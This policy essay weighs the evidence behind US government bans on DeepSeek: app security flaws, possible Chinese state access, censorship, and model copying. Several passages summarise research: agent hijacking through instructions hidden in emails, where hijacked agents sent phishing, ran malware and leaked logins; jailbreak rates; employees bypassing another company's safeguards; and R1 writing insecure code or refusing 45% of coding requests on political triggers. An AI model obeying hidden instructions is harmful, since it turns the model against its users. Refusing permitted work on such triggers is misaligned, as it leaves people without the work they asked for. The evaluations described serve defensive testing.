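Two widely cited technical studies found that DeepSeek protected its users' data poorly. This gave governments a good reason to keep the app off official phones, but poor security is not evidence that the Chinese state has access to that data.

NowSecure ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real Apple devices in early 2025, inspected its code and recorded its network traffic. The developers had switched off an Apple safeguard that stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections, and the app sent some registration and device data unencrypted. Anyone able to intercept the connection could read or change this data.

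The app also encrypted a user ID with an outdated method, using a key that anyone could find by taking the app's code apart. It stored usernames and passwords in a poorly protected file on the phone, though a thief would generally need the unlocked phone to get at them. The University of Waterloo's IT department independently confirmed the lack of encryption in transit and told staff and students to delete the app (*DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses*, 2025).

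NowSecure warned in its summary that the flaws could expose prompts. But its examples of unencrypted traffic come from the app registering a device, and the chat addresses it lists all use https, which encrypts the connection. So the published evidence does not show that a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could read an official's conversations.

The Pixel Envy blog post *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS* observed that NowSecure's most pressing concerns "have little to do with the app's country of origin." That is mostly right, although weak encryption can also help a foreign intelligence service. NowSecure pointed to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into US internet providers in 2024. Such a group could collect unencrypted traffic inside the United States without DeepSeek's help.

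In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a worse failure, a DeepSeek database that required no password. Its researchers reached it within minutes by checking about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses for unusual open connections. One table held more than a million log entries, dating back to January 6, with users' chats in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz listed the tables but, for ethical reasons, ran no more intrusive queries. It then told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

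The current state of the app's other flaws is less clear. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that by April 2025 DeepSeek had fixed several of the weaknesses foreign media had criticised, but it did not specify which ones. According to Bot Mutiny, Homeland Security's order nevertheless cites NowSecure's study as evidence that the iPhone app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities." The study was more than 17 months old when the department issued the order, and NowSecure recommends testing every new version of an app because apps change quickly.

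### The search for evidence of state access

Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found the most direct technical link between DeepSeek and the Chinese state. When a user logged in, DeepSeek's website loaded a deliberately obscured script. Feroot decoded it and found links to identity-checking systems that belong to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. US regulators refused in 2019 to let China Mobile operate in the country, and the Pentagon has linked it to the Chinese military.

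The Associated Press took the finding to two academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of UC Berkeley, and Tau reported that both confirmed the links. Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. They could not rule out such transfers for other users, and Reardon concluded that some users or login methods probably did activate the code. One innocent explanation is that the code helps China Mobile's subscribers log in. The researchers did not examine the phone app.

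The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in an April 2025 report, calling DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and its app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. Much of the report's evidence came from DeepSeek's privacy policy and Feroot's finding, and in discussing China Mobile the committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed." Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omitted that caveat and quoted the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the app a weapon "designed to spy on Americans."

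Homeland Security later cited both the House report and NowSecure's study. The official documents therefore repeat some of one another's evidence and are not fully independent.

The committee also described DeepSeek's ties to the state. The company works in a government-subsidised technology zone in Hangzhou, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms. These links are circumstantial, and the committee itself reported that Liang controls the company through a majority stake in the partnership that owns 99% of it. In its 2026 order, Homeland Security still called DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company," so its case depended on China's legal power over private firms, not on state ownership.

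Other allegations concern direct help to the Chinese military. *The Select* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to write code and develop models with potential uses in cyber warfare and surveillance. That alone does not prove that the company cooperated, since anyone can download its models. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, beyond making its models public, and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. If true, this would establish the cooperation that the argument for the bans had not shown. But the official spoke anonymously, and no public evidence accompanied the claim about user data.

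No public case shows the Chinese government obtaining US federal or state data through the DeepSeek app. But if an intelligence officer collected files from a server in China, researchers in the United States would not be able to detect it. US agencies may also know more than they have published, since the council that recommended the federal order can consider non-public information. The public record supports the bans as a precaution, because the data would be within Beijing's reach and US officials could not tell afterwards whether anyone had taken it.

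### Censorship and stolen technology

New York's concern about censorship is separate from the concern about data, because a chatbot could give slanted answers even if it kept no data. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and avoid anything that might encourage subversion. A state employee who used DeepSeek to draft a briefing on Taiwan might therefore get a distorted account without knowing it.

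The committee's figures on censorship are inconsistent. Its report, citing earlier work, said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of answers on topics that the party considers sensitive, but its press release applied the figure, as "more than 85%", to all of DeepSeek's responses. Banning the app also addresses only part of the problem. NowSecure warned that censorship built into the model remains in copies that other companies host, unless they modify it.

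Hochul's phrase "steal technology secrets" could mean stealing secrets that users type into the app, or copying American AI models through distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. The announcement refers to how people could use DeepSeek to steal the secrets, which suggests the first meaning. That would make the phrase part of the argument about data.

The House committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying US models on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness." Such copying harms American AI developers but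 does not expose state government data, and the Homeland Security order does not cite the accusation.

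## Objections to the bans and the points in dispute

Most of the objections to the DeepSeek bans concern how far they go and whom they target. Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that governments should keep risky apps off official devices but disliked rules aimed only at China. The Chinese government rejected the security argument itself. There is also a dispute over downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, which send no data to the company, and some doubt about whether the bans change what public employees do.

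### Singling out Chinese products

Galperin told StateScoop, in *Why state efforts to ban DeepSeek are different from the TikTok bans*, that barring apps with security problems from government use was "quite reasonable and prudent" and very common. She explained that before installing software, governments usually sign an agreement with the supplier that limits where the data is stored and who can see it. But she objected to "the trend of singling out Chinese products." She called it pernicious at a time when the Trump administration was letting the Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary body led by Elon Musk, into federal systems that held the personal and financial records of millions of Americans. She wanted states to improve data protection generally.

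A ban on DeepSeek does not stop employees from leaking files through American apps, but those apps do not carry the same legal risk. A state could require DeepSeek by contract to keep the state's data in a particular place, but the company would still be subject to Chinese law. The complaint about Musk's department is a better argument against the federal government than against the governors, who did not control access to federal systems.

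Galperin's criticism applies most to New York and Virginia, whose bans name only DeepSeek. She praised Texas for a more holistic approach because its ban also covered RedNote and other products. But StateScoop describes those products as affiliated with China and its ruling party, so the longer Texas list does little to meet her objection. SUNY's rule against entering sensitive information into any unauthorised AI tool, including American ones, came closer to what she wanted.

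### China's response

After the federal order became public in October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues." Mao also promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny, which took the remarks from TechCrunch, noted that neither TechCrunch's report nor the federal notice included a statement from DeepSeek. The company had earlier answered regulators in Italy and South Korea about their privacy laws, but not about the US bans.

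Mao's quoted remarks do not address the main claim against the app, that DeepSeek stores prompts in China, where the state can demand them. The charge of politicisation has more support. When the Commerce Department published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates." Uren (2025), in the Lawfare cybersecurity newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, wrote that "technical nuance isn't going to overcome big picture geopolitics." Uren was not worried about this, because users had plenty of other models. Even if a government has commercial motives, it can still be right to keep its files off a server in China.

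### Downloaded models and products built on them

The argument about data does not apply to downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models, because DeepSeek never sees what people type into them. The Pentagon and the Czech cybersecurity agency both made allowances for such copies.

The 2026 federal order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations." According to a BBC passage quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), this could mean only products that keep sending requests to a DeepSeek model, or any program that someone once wrote with DeepSeek's help. The second reading would be very hard to enforce, since finished code does not usually show which chatbot helped to write it.

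AI gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway are a further problem because they give customers access to many companies' models and can choose where to send each request. According to the BBC, an agency that has not restricted that choice could be using a DeepSeek model without knowing it.

The reply is that the model itself may be dangerous wherever it runs. Homeland Security raised the possibility of malware in its order, but none of the tests below reported any in the weights. The tests did find that the models were easy to manipulate and gave slanted answers on some subjects. These faults remain when an American company hosts the models.

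### The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the main government evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. Its results are therefore directly relevant to copies hosted in the United States.

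NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests on AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing a task, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

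CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safety rules. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

For a state benefits office, hijacking matters more than jailbreaking. Staff have little reason to ask for help with a crime, but an agent that processes applications from the public would read any instructions an applicant had hidden in one. Anyone could attempt this, with or without a link to China.

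American models can also be hijacked. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but some models failed far more often than others, so choosing a more robust model would still reduce the risk.

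CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Ticong gives the underlying rates as 5% for DeepSeek in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. For an employee working in English, the difference is only a few percentage points, on questions that CAISI chose because they were politically sensitive.

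An academic test of political bias supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) reports that R1 had the highest average bias score of six models, about 0.359, or 1.42 standard deviations above the group's mean. R1 scored this high because it gave stock nationalistic replies to prompts about China, such as those on Tiananmen Square. This bias is a good reason not to use R1 for a briefing on Taiwan, but it matters much less for summarising a road contract.

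CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, though about eight months behind the leading US models. In 2025, CAISI had found that one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. But V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest US competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

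CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro gives no results for hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship. CAISI's security figures therefore describe models from 2025, while the federal order of July 2026 covers all DeepSeek products. V4 Pro may be just as easy to hijack as R1-0528, but its scores for ability and cost don't show whether it is.

### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, tested whether R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Its researchers used the full open-weight model, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested.

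Another language model graded the security of the code. When the researchers compared its grades with a person's on 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always complied. In many of these cases, R1 worked out a detailed plan before refusing. Because there was no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights.

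CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values had accidentally taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this affected its work on unrelated tasks.

Uren found the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected CrowdStrike of picking the worst examples. CrowdStrike gave an exact failure rate for only one politically sensitive prompt, which mentioned Tibet. That rate was 27.2%, compared with DeepSeek's ordinary rate of 19%, which was close to the 16% of a Western open model. Each description of a customer produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, where the ordinary rate would give about 48. If Tibet was the worst of the 121 descriptions, luck probably accounts for part of the gap. But CrowdStrike reported statistically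 significant effects for several triggers, so luck is unlikely to explain everything.

Representative Darin LaHood, who co-sponsored the House bill against DeepSeek, cited the study as proof that the party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security." CrowdStrike attributed the results to an accident of training, and Uren called LaHood's comments "not entirely justified" on technical grounds. The study does give agencies a reason to test R1 before using it to write software. CrowdStrike recommended such testing for any coding assistant, since other models may also have trigger words.

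### Whether the bans change much

A ban achieves little if employees were not using the app or if existing controls already blocked it. There is some evidence of both in federal agencies. The Department of Agriculture told FedScoop in June 2025 that it had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, which its filter had stopped (*Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*). A former official said the Treasury's existing rules on IT suppliers would have kept DeepSeek out without naming it. A former White House official recalled an informal check across several agencies soon after DeepSeek's release that found nothing significant.

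These accounts do not show that the bans were pointless. The Department of Agriculture had blocked DeepSeek since January 28 and did not say whether anyone had tried it earlier. Employees who know that a site is blocked also have little reason to try it. At the Pentagon, which began its own block at about the same time, staff had already used DeepSeek for about two days. Blocking could be awkward even for a willing department, as the Transportation Department found when it first tried to block all of DeepSeek's web addresses.

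FedScoop's evidence concerns the federal government, so it does not show how often state employees used DeepSeek or whether any state punished someone for it. Answering those questions would require network logs, audits or disciplinary records from the states. Virginia's order should have produced at least some records, because it gave executive agencies a week to confirm in writing that they had complied. Those confirmations would show that agencies had acted on the order, but not whether employees used DeepSeek on their own phones.

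A former government official told FedScoop that a formal ban might have some benefit, but that it was more important for Congress to give federal staff better AI tools so that they would not turn to "worse Chinese models in the first place." Employees who have no approved chatbot can still take work home and use DeepSeek there.

### One benefits file in three places

Suppose a state agency employee wants to summarise a benefits file containing a family's income and medical details. The employee could paste it into the DeepSeek app on a state phone, into the same app on a personal phone at home, or into a DeepSeek model that a US cloud company runs on American servers. The table applies the three best-known state bans to each case.

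| Where the file goes | Does the data reach China? | Texas | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app on a state phone | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden to download the app, if the state's IT office manages the phone | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek app on a personal phone at home | Yes | Forbidden, because this is state business on a phone with a listed app | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek weights run by a US cloud company | No, if the company keeps the data on its US servers | Unclear; probably forbidden on the Texas A&M System's reading | Not covered | Not clearly covered |

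The largest gap in the bans is the use of personal phones. The family's details reach the same servers in China from a personal phone as from a state one, but only Texas forbids this use. Virginia's order, as Inside Global Tech summarises it, covers only state equipment and networks, which an employee on a personal phone at home doesn't use. In New York and Virginia, confidentiality law or an agency's own policy could still forbid staff to copy a client's file to a personal phone. SUNY's rule would cover an employee who did this with sensitive university information, because it restricts the information whatever the device.

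When a cloud company runs its own copy of the model, no data reaches DeepSeek, but a Texas agency that reads the state's list as broadly as the Texas A&M System did would still have to avoid the service. A federal civilian agency would need an exception to use it, and the Kansas law seems to forbid it on state devices as well.

### App or model

As the benefits file shows, what a ban should cover depends on whether the danger lies in the app or the model. If the main worry is that Beijing could read government data, a rule should cover that data on personal phones and could exempt American-hosted copies of the model. If the worry is the model itself, a ban has to cover cloud services, gateways and other companies' products, and whether employees use personal phones matters less. The federal order tries to deal with both risks, while New York's ban covers only the app, and only on some equipment.

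### Company, country or security standard

A ban on one company is easy to understand, but people can easily get around it by switching to a similar product. New York's and Virginia's bans do not mention Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi. NIST reports that when CAISI tested the model Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, it repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English, Kimi's figure fell to 7%. Someone worried about censorship would therefore gain little by replacing DeepSeek with Kimi for work in Chinese.

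Banning by country, as Kansas does for models controlled by six governments, closes that gap. The legal argument supports this approach because Chinese intelligence law applies to every company in China. The security argument supports it less well because Chinese models seem to differ in how secure they are. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese models it had tested. But NIST (2026) added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

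A rule based on a security standard would be closest to what Galperin wanted. The Department of Agriculture already did something similar when it blocked DeepSeek and other public AI sites according to Microsoft's risk ratings. But such a rule needs someone to test each product and retest it as models change. It would also have to count a supplier's legal obligations as a risk. Otherwise, a well-built Chinese app could pass while storing its data where the Chinese government could obtain it.

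### How much proof a precaution needs

When Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the House bill in February 2025, he said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. No public evidence has yet shown this, so critics can fairly object when officials present a risk of theft as proven theft.

However, supporters of a device ban do not need to prove a theft. Employees can use other chatbots, so the ban barely inconveniences them. A state could not detect copying on a server in China, so if it waited for proof, it might never get any.

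The same reasoning is weaker for products built on DeepSeek's open weights. Banning these products is more burdensome because suppliers have to find out how their software was made and agencies lose a capable and often cheap model. The data doesn't have to go to China, so secret copying there is not the problem. Researchers can also download and test the weights, so a government that thinks a newer model such as V4 Pro is dangerous could publish test results that others can check.
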